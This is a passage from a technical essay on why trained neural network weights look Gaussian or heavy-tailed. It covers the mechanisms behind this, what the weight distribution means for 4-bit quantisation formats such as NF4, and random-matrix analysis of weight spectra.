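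One plausible reason is that a trained weight is a sum of very many small updates. Most language models train with AdamW, which is Adam plus weight decay, a steady shrinking of every weight by a small fraction per step. With learning rate $\eta$, decay strength $\gamma$ and rescaled gradient $u_t$, the weight after $T$ steps is

$$w_T = (1-\eta\gamma)^T w_0 \;-\; \eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(1-\eta\gamma)^{T-1-t}\,u_t.$$

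By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small, weakly dependent terms is close to Gaussian even when the terms are not. For example, if each update were +1 or −1 with equal probability, it would have an excess kurtosis of −2, but the sum of a hundred independent updates would have an excess kurtosis of only −0.02.

This account also predicts that the standard deviation of the weights should settle at a value proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/\gamma}$ after long training. Ding found a correlation of 0.94 between predicted and actual values across the five Pythia sizes, though predictions for single models were off by 7 to 36%. The formula fails between model families. OLMo-1-7B and OLMo-2-7B have the same published learning rate and decay, but their typical weights differ fivefold in size.

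The absolute size of the weights does not fit independent updates either. Adam rescales gradients to a typical size of about 1, so independent updates would give the weights of Pythia-70m a standard deviation of about 0.2, or roughly 0.15 after allowing for the falling learning rate. Ding's measurements imply about 0.025. Successive updates must therefore mostly cancel, presumably because the loss pushes a weight back when it drifts. A steady push like this only makes the constant $a$ slightly smaller, and the weight stays Gaussian.

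Even if every weight is Gaussian in this way, the histogram of the whole matrix would have heavier tails than a Gaussian if some neurons received larger updates than others, because the weights would then have different variances.

Training from uniformly distributed initial weights would test this account. If the accumulated change is independent of the initial weights and three times as large, the excess kurtosis should go from −1.2 to about −0.01. If the task or the architecture preserves the initial shape, the histogram should stay flat. Ding's models all started from Gaussian weights, so they are not evidence for one explanation over the other.

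### Random growth and shrinkage

The loss does not always push back equally hard, because each batch contains different examples. Consider a model with one weight that predicts $y$ as $xw$ and trains on one example at a time with the loss $\tfrac12(xw-y)^2$. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) gives

$$w' = (1-\eta x^2)\,w + \eta x y,$$

so $a = 1-\eta x^2$ is random. An example with a small $x$ leaves the weight almost unchanged, and one with a very large $x$ overshoots and makes it bigger.

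Suppose the weight has settled into a distribution with $P(|w|>t) = c/t^{\alpha}$ for large $t$. Multiplying by $a$ turns this into $c\,E|a|^{\alpha}/t^{\alpha}$, and $b$ hardly matters when $w$ is large. The distribution reproduces itself only if

$$E|a|^{\alpha} = 1.$$

This condition determines the tail index $\alpha$, with smaller values meaning heavier tails. The theory of such recursions goes back to Harry Kesten in 1973. *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu, 2020) applied it to linear regression.

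For a numerical case, let $x$ be standard normal. Then $E x^2 = 1$ and $E x^4 = 3$, and the condition for $\alpha = 2$ is

$$E a^2 = 1 - 2\eta + 3\eta^2 = 1,$$

which gives $\eta = 2/3$. At that learning rate the average factor is 1/3, so a typical step shrinks the weight considerably. But about one step in twelve makes it larger, and an example with $x = 3$ multiplies it by −5. That is enough to make the variance infinite: a weight beyond ten times a given large threshold is only a hundred times rarer than one beyond the threshold itself. The kurtosis becomes infinite much earlier, at $\eta \approx 0.383$, where $\alpha = 4$. None of this requires heavy-tailed data.

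With $d$ weights, batches of $B$ examples and input variance $\sigma^2$, the variance becomes infinite at

$$\eta_{\text{crit}} = \frac{2B}{\sigma^2(d+B+1)}.$$

For 100 weights and $\sigma^2 = 1$, this is about 0.02 with single examples and 0.33 with batches of 20. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues simulated regression with 100 weights, running each setting 1,600 times. The estimated tail index fell as they raised the learning rate or reduced the batch size, as the theory predicts. This is good experimental evidence that the mechanism works for regression.

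The evidence for neural networks is weaker. In small fully connected networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR10 (small colour photographs), the estimated index of every layer tracked $\eta/B$. In an 11-layer convolutional network, the index tracked $\eta/B$ in layers 2 to 8, while layers 1, 9 and 10 looked Gaussian. But these estimates pool the entries of a layer as if they were independent draws from one distribution. The estimator compares the typical size of a sum of several entries with that of a single entry. If half the weights were Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and half with 2, in random order, sums of ten would give an index of about 1.8 instead of the Gaussian value of 2. An index below 2 could therefore come from unequal standard deviations, without any random multiplication.

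In theory, if a model can fit every example exactly, $b$ is zero when we measure $w$ from the best solution. The weight then converges to a single value instead of a heavy-tailed distribution.

In *Extended critical regimes of deep neural networks*, Qu, Wardak and Gong (2022) trained an MNIST network with four hidden layers, using ordinary SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 128. The weights stayed Gaussian for about 200 epochs (passes through the data), or some 94,000 steps. By about epoch 220 they had become heavy-tailed, and they stayed that way. A recursion with fixed statistics would not obviously produce such a late and sudden change, so something in the training must have changed first.

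Qu and colleagues also examined 699 weight matrices from ten pretrained networks. Almost all had a fitted index below 1.95, which indicates heavier tails than a Gaussian's, but the fits don't identify the cause. Their tests rejected a Gaussian for over 99% of the matrices, though with this many entries a test will reject a Gaussian even when the departure from it is very small.

### The update rule

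Adaptive algorithms weaken the multiplicative effect because they divide each gradient by its recent typical size. When Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues replaced SGD with RMSProp, a forerunner of Adam, most of the estimated indices in the simulated regression rose to around 2. This is consistent with the nearly Gaussian feed-forward weights of language models, which are trained with Adam, though a regression with 100 weights is very different from a language model.

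Liu (2026), in *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*, trained two-layer networks on the full dataset at every step, which removes gradient noise. Many runs with Adam and AdamW still developed heavy-tailed spectra. Plain gradient descent and signGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient, did not produce them at any setting Liu tried. These results need not contradict the regression experiment, because Liu measured the spectrum of each matrix and the regression experiment measured how weights vary between runs. A matrix can have a heavy-tailed spectrum and ordinary-looking entries. Liu's runs do show that a heavy-tailed spectrum is not evidence that gradient noise was at work.

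Pogodin and colleagues studied the update rule more directly. Ordinary gradient descent adds each change to the weight itself. Mirror descent, a more general method, adds it to a transformed weight $h(w)$ and then transforms back:

$$h(w') = h(w) - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

With $h(w) = w$ this is ordinary gradient descent. With $h(w) = \mathrm{sign}(w)\,(\log|w| + 1)$, each step multiplies the weight by a factor, and large weights change more than small ones.

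The changes add up in $h(w)$, so the central limit theorem applies to the total change in $h(w)$. For linear regression, Pogodin and colleagues proved that this total approaches a Gaussian when there are many more weights than examples and the inputs are weakly correlated. The sum runs over training examples, not time steps. Under the multiplicative rule, the change in the logarithm of a weight's magnitude is therefore Gaussian, and the weight is multiplied by a log-normal factor. If all weights start with the same magnitude and random signs, and the logarithm's standard deviation grows to 1, their kurtosis is $e^4 \approx 55$.

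The group tested this by fine-tuning image networks with 0.3 to 53.4 million parameters under three update rules. They measured the area between the cumulative curves of the weight changes and of a Gaussian, and it was below 0.2 in every case. That alone is weak evidence, since a Laplace distribution would score about 0.15. The comparison between rules is stronger evidence, because with few exceptions the changes looked most Gaussian under the transformation that belonged to the rule used. The multiplicative rule was especially easy to recognise.

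Only the update rule differed in this experiment, so it isolates the rule's effect, but only for small changes to an already trained network. Another limitation is that Adam does not correspond to any fixed $h$. The experiment was motivated by the observation that connection strengths in the brain are often roughly log-normal, which suggests that they do not change by ordinary gradient descent.

### When neurons learn a feature

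Outside the lazy regime, some neurons come to respond to a particular pattern in the input, and the weights can then form groups. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) modelled this grouping in grokking, where a network first memorises its training data and only much later, often abruptly, learns to handle new examples. Their theory extends an earlier Gaussian theory to mixtures of Gaussians. It has one phase in which the weights follow a single Gaussian, adapted to the task, and two in which they follow a mixture.

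*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises the theory that memorising and generalising are competing minima. In this theory, stronger regularisation or longer training makes the generalising minimum the more stable one, and the network jumps to it, like water freezing. The theory covers simplified two-layer networks, where simulations support it.

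Whether such a mixture shows up in a histogram of the entries depends on how many inputs the learned pattern involves. Suppose each of many neurons has 1,000 incoming weights with standard deviation 1. A tenth of the neurons then learn a pattern, which adds +4 or −4 to their weights along one direction $v$. Projected onto $v$, the neurons' weights have an excess kurtosis of about 2.7, which is easy to detect. But if $v$ is spread evenly over the 1,000 inputs, each entry moves by only $4/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.13$, and the excess kurtosis of the entries is about 0.00002. If $v$ involves only one input, the excess of 2.7 appears in that input's column.

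Feature learning can therefore leave the histogram Gaussian or give it heavy tails, depending on how many inputs a feature uses. Rubin and colleagues suggest watching for outliers along a network's dominant directions as a sign that the network is close to grokking. The sudden change in Qu's MNIST network could be a transition of this kind, but we can't tell from a histogram of entries alone.

### Singular values that repel one another

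In 1962 the physicist Freeman Dyson described how the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix move when its entries jitter at random. Aarts, Lucini and Park (2024), in *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion*, applied this to training. Let $x_i$ be the squared singular values of a weight matrix. In one step, each of them changes by

$$\Delta x_i = K_i + \sqrt{2}\,g_i\,\xi_i + g_i^2\sum_{k\neq i}\frac{1}{x_i - x_k},$$

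where $K_i$ is the pull of the loss, $\xi_i$ is standard normal noise and $g_i$ is its strength. The sum pushes neighbouring values apart, and it grows without limit as they approach each other.

The pull is proportional to the learning rate $\eta$. The noise variance is proportional to $\eta^2/B$, because averaging over a batch of $B$ examples reduces the noise. When the two balance, the variance of $x_i$ is proportional to

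$$\frac{\eta^2/B}{\eta} = \frac{\eta}{B}.$$

Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size should therefore leave the final distribution unchanged, a rule practitioners had already noticed. A larger $\eta/B$ widens the distribution of each singular value here, but makes the tails heavier in the multiplicative-noise theory. Because both theories involve this ratio, showing that some property of the weights depends on it is not enough to choose between them.

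Aarts and colleagues tested the prediction on restricted Boltzmann machines, simple two-layer networks that learn the statistics of their data. Each had ten visible and ten hidden units, and the group trained 7,500 machines per setting. The target contained four pairs of equal eigenvalues. The trained machines never reproduced them exactly, because the repulsion kept each pair apart. With $s$ the gap divided by its mean, the gaps followed the curve

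$$P(s) = \frac{\pi}{2}\,s\,e^{-\pi s^2/4},$$

known as the Wigner surmise, which is zero at $s = 0$. The mean gap grew in proportion to $\sqrt{\eta/B}$ when they varied learning rate and batch size separately. This is a direct test of the mechanism, and it succeeded.

They also tested a model in which one 2 × 2 matrix learns to copy another. They had to add noise by hand, because the natural noise fades as the copy improves. The noise may also fade in a real network that fits its training data very well. *Random Matrix Theory for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Park, Favoni and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to a linear network with one hidden layer.

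The evidence is weaker for transformers. In *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning*, Aarts, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2024) trained a tiny language model with 0.21 million parameters at least 50 times. The gaps between eigenvalues of the key matrices matched the Wigner surmise after training, but they also matched it before training, as random matrices do. The match therefore does not show that repulsion during training produced it. During training, 15 to 25% of the spectrum moved into a tail outside the Marchenko–Pastur law. Aarts and colleagues did not test the $\eta/B$ rule on this model because its optimizer, AdamW, adapts its step sizes.

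The equation describes only singular values. Many matrices with very different entries have the same singular values, so the equation cannot explain why a histogram of entries is or isn't Gaussian.

### What is different about queries and keys?

The query and key matrices of a language model lose their Gaussian shape during training, while the feed-forward matrices beside them keep it, even though both are trained by the same algorithm on the same data. Ding lists several possible causes but does not isolate the effect of any of them.

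One possible explanation is that AdamW tends to take steps of nearly equal size for every weight. This cannot fully explain the difference, because the feed-forward matrices receive such steps too. Another is that selective attention requires some directions to be much stronger than others, which would produce the mixtures described above. A third is that some attention heads learn to do nothing on most inputs. Such heads need extreme attention scores, and the resulting gradients may distort the key matrix.

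The amount of training may also matter. Ding measures it by $T\eta\gamma$, the number of steps times the learning rate times the decay strength. In the Pythia models, the median $k$ of the combined query, key and value matrices tends to fall as $T\eta\gamma$ rises, and is lowest where $T\eta\gamma$ reaches 1.43. The pattern has exceptions, and model size changes along with $T\eta\gamma$. Pooling three matrices of different widths would also lower $k$.

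A better clue may be that the query and key matrices in OLMo-1-7B have an unusual number of very small weights, down to about 0.00001, in many of the middle and later blocks. Much of their departure from a Gaussian therefore comes from these small weights, which none of the theories of heavy tails was meant to explain. Weight decay could produce them. At OLMo's published peak learning rate and decay strength, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks by a factor of $e$ every 33,000 steps. Adam normally scales small gradients up, so weight decay would have this effect only where the gradient is practically zero, as it might be in a head that does nothing. Retraining the model with weight decay switched off for only the query and key matrices would show whether the small weights disappear.

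## What the shape of the distribution means for storing weights in few bits

Quantisation saves storage by rounding each weight to one of a small set of levels. Using four bits per weight instead of 16 allows only sixteen levels, but shrinks a model with 7 billion weights from 14 gigabytes to 3.5. The shape of the weight distribution determines how much the rounding harms the model. Levels designed for a Gaussian should work well if trained weights are close to Gaussian, but levels designed for a heavier-tailed distribution should do better if the tails matter. Comparing the performance of the compressed models therefore tests how well a Gaussian describes individual weights.

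### Sixteen levels from a bell curve

Layers differ in the size of their weights, so the levels need a scale. The usual method cuts a matrix into blocks of, say, 64 weights and divides each block by its largest magnitude, which puts every number between −1 and 1. The software then rounds these numbers to the levels and stores the largest magnitude as the block's scale. A 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight.

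Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLORA*, designed a popular set of levels called 4-bit NormalFloat, or NF4. They wanted each level to represent the same share of Gaussian weights, so that none of the sixteen codes would go to waste. Yoshida (2023), in *NF4 Isn't Information Theoretically Optimal (and that's Good)*, sets out the recipe. Let $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ be the value below which a share $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies, and let $\delta = 31/960 \approx 0.032$. Take eight evenly spaced probabilities from $\delta$ to ½ and nine from ½ to $1-\delta$, apply $\Phi^{-1}$ to all of them, drop the duplicate zero, and divide by the largest result, 1.848. The second probability, for example, is 0.099, which gives −1.287 and then −0.696. The sixteen levels are

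−1, −0.696, −0.525, −0.395, −0.284, −0.185, −0.091, 0, 0.080, 0.161, 0.246, 0.338, 0.441, 0.563, 0.723, 1.

They are lopsided because an even number of levels has to include an exact zero. (The blog post *Gaussian distributed weights for LLMs* (2026) reproduces them with a constant of 929/960 that it calls a mystery. It is $1-\delta$.)

Here is a block of six weights, with a largest magnitude of 0.040:

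| Weight | Divided by 0.040 | Nearest level | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.021 | 0.525 | 0.563 | 0.0225 |
| −0.013 | −0.325 | −0.284 | −0.0114 |
| 0.004 | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.0032 |
| −0.040 | −1 | −1 | −0.0400 |
| 0.009 | 0.225 | 0.246 | 0.0098 |
| 0.028 | 0.700 | 0.723 | 0.0289 |

No weight changes by more than 0.0016. If the fourth weight were ten times larger, at −0.40, the others would shrink to between −0.03 and 0.07 after scaling. Three of them would round to zero, and the other two would both decode to 0.032. Blocks are small because one large weight can wipe out most of the information about the other weights in its block.

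Dettmers and colleagues compared NF4 with sixteen evenly spaced levels on models from four families. They measured perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (a perplexity of 20 is as bad as guessing uniformly among 20 tokens). Mean perplexity was 34.34 with even spacing and 27.41 with NF4, so a bell curve clearly describes the weights better than a flat distribution does.

Dettmers and colleagues also ran a normality test on the weights of each hidden neuron in LLaMA 7B. The test rejected normality for 7.5% of the neurons, at a threshold where it would reject 5% of exact Gaussians. The neurons had different normal distributions, which is one reason a histogram of their pooled weights has heavy tails. Block scaling largely removes this effect, because a block usually holds weights from a single neuron.

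### Why equal use is the wrong aim

NF4 does not use its 16 levels equally often. In a block of 64 Gaussian weights, the largest magnitude is typically about 2.55 standard deviations, so dividing the block by it leaves the other weights with a standard deviation of about 0.39. The NF4 levels are quantiles of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/1.848, or 0.54. The scaled weights are therefore more concentrated around zero than that distribution, except for the largest one in each block, which always lands on −1 or 1. Yoshida found that individual levels held between 2% and 9% of the weights of LLaMA-13B, whereas equal use would give 6.25%. The mismatch grows with block size. In a typical block of 4,096, fewer than 1% of the weights fall on the top two levels.

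Yoshida also built levels with exactly equal use, and they performed worse than NF4. A short calculation explains why. Suppose a region of width $w$ contains a share $p$ of the weights and gets $n$ evenly spaced levels. Rounding within it contributes

$$\frac{p\,w^2}{12\,n^2}$$

to the average squared error. Adding one more level reduces this by an amount proportional to $p/n^3$. The total is smallest when that gain is the same in every region, so $n$ should be proportional to $\sqrt[3]{p}$. A region with eight times as many weights deserves only twice as many levels. For a standard normal distribution, the cube root of the density is another normal curve with standard deviation $\sqrt3$, so the best levels are much more spread out than the equal-use ones.

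In *Improving Block-Wise LLM Quantization by 4-bit Block-Wise Optimal Float (BOF4)*, Blumenberg, Graave and Fingscheidt (2025) calculated the best quantization levels for Gaussian weights when each block is divided by its largest absolute value. Their best variant instead divides by the weight with the largest absolute value, keeping its sign, so that this weight always becomes +1 and no level has to be reserved for −1. On Llama-3.1 8B, this variant cut the squared error by 12% compared with NF4 and lowered the perplexity from 8.53 to 8.46.

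Lower squared error does not always mean lower perplexity, though. When Blumenberg and colleagues forced their levels to include −1, 0 and 1, the squared error rose by 4% but the perplexity fell from 8.81 to 8.51. Most of the improvement came from having an exact zero. Yoshida had noticed the same effect but did not explain it.

### Levels for heavier tails

In *Learning from Students*, Dotzel and colleagues replaced the normal distribution used to derive NF4 with a Student-t distribution. Most of their fits had single-digit degrees of freedom (6.8 on average for LLaMA2-7B), and they fixed $\nu = 5$ for the new format, SF4. With blocks of 128 weights, SF4 beat NF4 on six of seven models at predicting the last word of a passage. LLaMA2-7B scored 71.96% with SF4, 71.20% with NF4 and 73.92% uncompressed. SF4's advantage depended on how many weights shared a scale. On Phi-2, averaged over six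 tasks, NF4 lost 4.9% of the original accuracy and SF4 lost 3.7% when each output channel had a single scale, but NF4 was slightly ahead with blocks of 32.

Some of the fits look doubtful. BLOOM-560M and Falcon-7B have identical values in every column, so at least one set is probably a copying error. For Mistral-7B the average $\nu$ is 1.66, which implies infinite variance and a Weibull shape of about 1, but Ding found almost the Gaussian shape in that model's feed-forward matrices.

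Other measurements point to milder tails. *Distribution-Aware Companding Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) fitted three distributions to each of 192 parts of LLaMA-3-8B. The logistic, a bell curve with excess kurtosis 1.2, fitted best in 109 parts, the normal in 77 and the Laplace in only 6. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) did find that a Laplace describes the weights of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well, but it pooled matrices of different widths.

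*Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation* (Orr, Ribar and Luschi, 2025) compares formats on eleven language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The weights' tails looked most like those of a Student-t distribution. With block scaling at four bits, cube-root levels for a Student-t or a Laplace generally did best, and NF4 performed about as well as cube-root levels for a Gaussian. SF4 did worse than NF4, contrary to Dotzel's result. Orr and colleagues suggest that their more precise block scales may explain the disagreement. Accounting for heavy tails can therefore improve a format, but a heavy-tailed format with poorly placed levels can still do worse than a Gaussian one.

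*CubicQuant* (2026) gives exact figures for the quantization error on Laplace data with a fixed scale. At four bits, the error is 2.74% of the variance with evenly spaced levels and 1.73% with the best levels.

The cost of ignoring the tails altogether is far higher. Orr and colleagues stored Llama 3.1 8B at about three bits per weight and tested it on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions:

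| Storage method | Bits per weight | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 16 | 90.0% |
| One scale per matrix, based on the typical weight | 3.00 | 27.2% |
| One scale per block, based on the largest weight | 3.25 | 33.0% |
| One scale per matrix, largest 0.1% of weights kept separately | 3.05 | 71.6% |
| One scale per matrix, then lossless compression | 3.00 | 84.4% |

Storing one weight in a thousand separately, the very large ones that a histogram barely shows, raises the score from roughly chance to 71.6%. Lossless compression does better still because it gives common levels short codes and rare levels long ones, so the grid can extend far enough to cover the outliers. Retraining the rounded model raises the score to 84.2% with block scaling but leaves it at 27.2% with a single scale.

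### Rotating the large weights away

Instead of fitting the levels to the weights, engineers can change the weights to fit the levels. An orthogonal matrix $Q$ rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so $Q^{\mathsf T}Q$ is the identity and

$$Wx = (WQ^{\mathsf T})(Qx).$$

As *ButterflyQuant* (2025) explains, the computer stores a rounded version of $WQ^{\mathsf T}$ and rotates the input by $Q$ to match. Without the rounding, the layer's output would be exactly the same as with $W$. One can also rotate the output side and undo that rotation afterwards.

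The usual choice for $Q$ is a Hadamard matrix, in which every entry is $\pm1/\sqrt n$, combined with random sign flips. For $n = 4$ it is

$$H = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose a 4 × 4 matrix $W$ has a weight of 8 in the top left corner and zeros everywhere else. Then $HWH^{\mathsf T}$ has a 2 in all sixteen positions. The largest weight falls from 8 to 2, but the only nonzero singular value is 8 in both matrices. Rotation never changes the singular values, because turning an ellipsoid does not change the lengths of its axes.

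In a large matrix, the same operation makes the histogram nearly Gaussian. Each new entry is the sum of all the old entries with various signs, divided by $n$, so the central limit theorem usually applies. For example, suppose a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has independent standard normal entries, except for one weight of 100. The kurtosis of its entries is about 97. Rotating both sides spreads the large weight over a million positions, shifting each entry by only 0.1, and the kurtosis falls to 3. The rotation doesn't change the largest singular value, which is about 110, compared with 64 for the random part alone.

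Like the earlier example, the rotated matrix contains a rank-one pattern too faint to see in a histogram. Reversing the rotation gathers the pattern back into a single weight. Whether entries look Gaussian therefore depends on the coordinates, and a Gaussian histogram does not show whether the matrix contains learned structure. *QAM-W* (2026), a method that uses Hadamard rotation, notes that preserving lengths does not prove that the rotated weights are Gaussian or independent.

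The original coordinates are not arbitrary, however, because ReLU acts on each one separately. Heavy tails before rotation therefore carry information about how the network uses individual neurons, and a histogram of the rotated weights does not show it.

In real models, rotation brings the weights much closer to a Gaussian. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) measured excess kurtosis between 0.7 and 6.1 across matrix types in Qwen models, and rotation lowered it for every type. In *PolarQuant* (2026), the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between rotated weights and a Gaussian is typically below 0.01.

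*ApexQuant* (2026) relies on this to compress a model without using any data. It rotates the weights, rounds them to two bits, then repeats both steps on the remaining error. On the language model Phi-1.5, the relative error after one to four passes was 0.342, 0.117, 0.040 and 0.014. On Clay, a model for satellite images, the errors were the same to within 0.0001. Each pass cuts the error by a factor of about 2.9, whatever the network has learned. Rounding an exact Gaussian to its best four levels would leave 11.75% of the variance, a relative error of 0.343, which is nearly the same as after the first pass. Two passes use four bits per weight and leave an error of 0.117, slightly more than the 0.097 that the best sixteen levels would leave on a Gaussian, but the method allows stopping after any number of passes.

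It is less clear that the Gaussian shape itself helps. *Any Orthogonal Transform Will Do* (2026) tested rotations on networks that sharpen images and attributed the benefit mainly to the smaller range of the weights. Random rotations and a cosine transform had effects similar to those of the Hadamard matrix. But a rotation that shrinks the range also makes the histogram more Gaussian, so these tests could not separate the two effects.

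Orr and colleagues found that random rotations help when a whole matrix shares one scale and every weight gets the same number of bits. Rotation was unnecessary with block scaling, separately stored outliers or lossless compression, and no rotated fixed-length format matched lossless compression. One possible reason is that the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance, so it is the hardest to compress. On a fine grid, Laplace weights take about 0.1 bits less per weight than Gaussian ones with the same variance, and rotating them first loses that saving because it makes them roughly Gaussian.

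## The spectrum of a trained matrix: random bulk and learned outliers

Rotating a matrix hides its large weights but leaves its singular values unchanged. The singular values can therefore reveal a learned pattern that doesn't show up in a histogram of entries. Random matrix theory predicts quite precisely the singular values of a matrix with no pattern. In small image networks, most singular values match that prediction and the exceptions are mostly large. In language models, some of the exceptions are unusually small, and deleting singular values that look random can still make the model much worse.

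### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Take a matrix with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, where $m \le n$, and let its entries be independent with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the matrix is large, its singular values $\nu$ have the density

$$P(\nu) = \frac{n/m}{\pi\tilde\sigma^2\nu}\sqrt{(\nu_+^2-\nu^2)(\nu^2-\nu_-^2)}, \qquad \nu_\pm = \tilde\sigma\left(1 \pm \sqrt{m/n}\right), \qquad \tilde\sigma = \sigma\sqrt{n},$$

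between the edges $\nu_-$ and $\nu_+$, and practically none lie outside them. Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur published this law in 1967.

The image classifier of Thamm and colleagues has 512 × 512 matrices between its hidden layers. Their initial weights come from the Glorot uniform distribution, whose variance is 2 divided by the sum of the numbers of inputs and outputs. The variance is therefore 2/1,024 = 1/512, so $\tilde\sigma = 1$ and the edges are 0 and 2. The density simplifies to $\sqrt{4-\nu^2}/\pi$, a flattened quarter circle, and about 200 of the 512 singular values should be above 1.

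When the matrix is not square, the lower edge is above zero. A 4,096 × 1,024 matrix with $\tilde\sigma = 1$ has singular values between 0.5 and 1.5, so a value of 0.2 would be as anomalous as a value of 3.

In a finite matrix, the edges of the bulk are slightly blurred. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) corrects for this. For a random 512 × 512 matrix, the corrected threshold is 2.004, which the largest singular value exceeds in one draw out of ten.

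The Marchenko–Pastur law requires independent entries with finite variance, but they need not be Gaussian. Uniform entries, Laplace entries and coin flips between $+\sigma$ and $-\sigma$ all give the same curve, so a spectrum that fits it is not evidence that the entries are Gaussian. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) relies on this when it uses the law as the baseline for randomised versions of the matrices, since it assumes that the entries of well-trained networks typically follow a Laplace distribution.

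However, a single very large entry can also produce an outlier. An entry of 1.5 in the 512 × 512 matrix, 34 standard deviations from the mean, acts as a rank-one pattern of strength 1.5 and gives a singular value of about 2.17. Shuffling the entries distinguishes the two cases because it removes an outlier caused by a pattern spread over many entries, but not one caused by a single entry.

### When a pattern leaves the bulk

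In a square matrix with edge 2, a rank-one pattern produces an outlier, at $\theta + 1/\theta$, only if its strength $\theta$ is above 1. This threshold comes from an equation that Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi derived for the position $z$ of an outlier. For a square matrix it is

$$\varphi(z) = \frac{1}{\theta}, \qquad \varphi(z) = \text{average of } \frac{z}{z^2-\nu^2} \text{ over the bulk} = \frac{z - \sqrt{z^2-4}}{2}.$$

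The function $\varphi$ equals 1 at the edge and falls towards 0 as $z$ grows. If $\theta$ is below 1, then $1/\theta$ is above 1, so no position beyond the edge solves the equation.

In the 512 × 512 matrix the squared singular values add up to about 512, so even a fairly small pattern can become visible:

| Strength $\theta$ | $\theta^2$ relative to the noise total | Largest singular value | Squared cosine with the true direction |
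|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1% | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.3% | 2.03 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 3.1% | 4.25 | 0.94 |

These are limits for very large matrices, but they are accurate for small ones too. Nishikawa and colleagues added patterns of strength 3 and 2 to 100 random matrices of size 100 × 200. The squared cosines averaged 0.940 and 0.859, close to the predicted 0.939 and 0.860.

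With the same noise per entry, weaker patterns can be detected in a smaller matrix. In a 4,096 × 1,024 matrix, the threshold drops to $(1/4)^{1/4} \approx 0.71$. A pattern of strength 1, which produces no outlier in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, here produces a singular value of 1.58, just outside the bulk's edge at 1.5.

An outlier just beyond the edge is a sign of a pattern but a poor copy of it. Suppose we want to reconstruct the pattern from a noisy square matrix. Keeping an outlier at $\nu = \theta + 1/\theta$, rather than discarding it, changes the squared error by

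$$\nu^2 - 2\nu\theta\left(1-\frac{1}{\theta^2}\right) = \nu\left(\frac{3}{\theta}-\theta\right),$$

which is an improvement only if $\theta > \sqrt3$. The outlier is then above $4/\sqrt3 \approx 2.31$, which is the result in the title of *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (2013). Outliers between 2 and 2.31 have directions so inaccurate that keeping them makes the reconstruction worse.

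For a trained matrix nobody knows $\sigma$ in advance, so researchers estimate it from the bulk, and the number of outliers they count depends on the estimation method. Nishikawa and colleagues compared two methods on small image networks. In the first layer of a fully connected network trained on CIFAR10, one method gave 226 outliers among the 1,024 singular values and the other gave 260. In the second layer, which has 512 singular values, the counts were 95 and 112. In a layer of the larger AlexNet that has 4,096 singular values, both methods gave 10.

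### Four tests on a small image classifier

Thamm and colleagues trained their classifier on CIFAR10 until it labelled every training image correctly. It labelled 54.7% of new images correctly. They then checked its trained weight matrices against random matrix theory in four ways.

The simplest check is to fit a Marchenko–Pastur curve to the singular values. Thamm and colleagues set the lower edge at the smallest singular value and fitted the upper edge and $\sigma$ separately, which gave the curve more free parameters than the Marchenko–Pastur law has. In the matrix between the first two hidden layers, most singular values fitted a curve similar to the one from before training, but some lay well above it. This test can detect patterns strong enough to produce singular values outside the bulk. Because of the extra free parameters, a good fit is weaker evidence that the bulk itself is random.

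The next test compares the gaps between neighbouring singular values with those expected in a random matrix. "Unfolding" first rescales the singular values so that the average gap is 1 everywhere in the spectrum. In a random matrix, the gaps then follow the Wigner surmise, under which fewer than 1% are shorter than a tenth of the average, compared with 9.5% if the singular values were independent. The test's p-value is the chance that gaps from a random matrix would deviate from this prediction at least as much as the observed gaps do, and researchers usually reject randomness when it is below 0.05. The p-values for the three large weight matrices were 0.35, 0.40 and 0.81. Across 22 matrices from eight trained networks, including AlexNet and VGG, they ranged from 0.16 to 0.99.

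These p-values are weaker evidence of randomness than they seem. Unfolding discards the sizes of the singular values, so cubing every singular value would leave the unfolded gaps unchanged. Adding noise to a structured matrix also makes its singular values repel one another. The test is better at detecting matrices that split into unrelated blocks, such as a diagonal matrix of random numbers, which fails it.

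The number variance tests for the same regularity over longer stretches of the spectrum. Take a window that should contain $l$ unfolded singular values on average, slide it along the spectrum and compute the variance of the number inside. For a random matrix it is approximately

$$\Sigma^2(l) = \frac{2}{\pi^2}\left[\ln(2\pi l) + 0.577 + 1 - \frac{\pi^2}{8}\right].$$

For $l = 10$ the formula gives a variance of 0.91, whereas independent values would give 10. In the trained matrices the variance grew logarithmically, as the formula predicts, and training had changed it very little. Thamm and colleagues judged the agreement from plots and gave no p-values.

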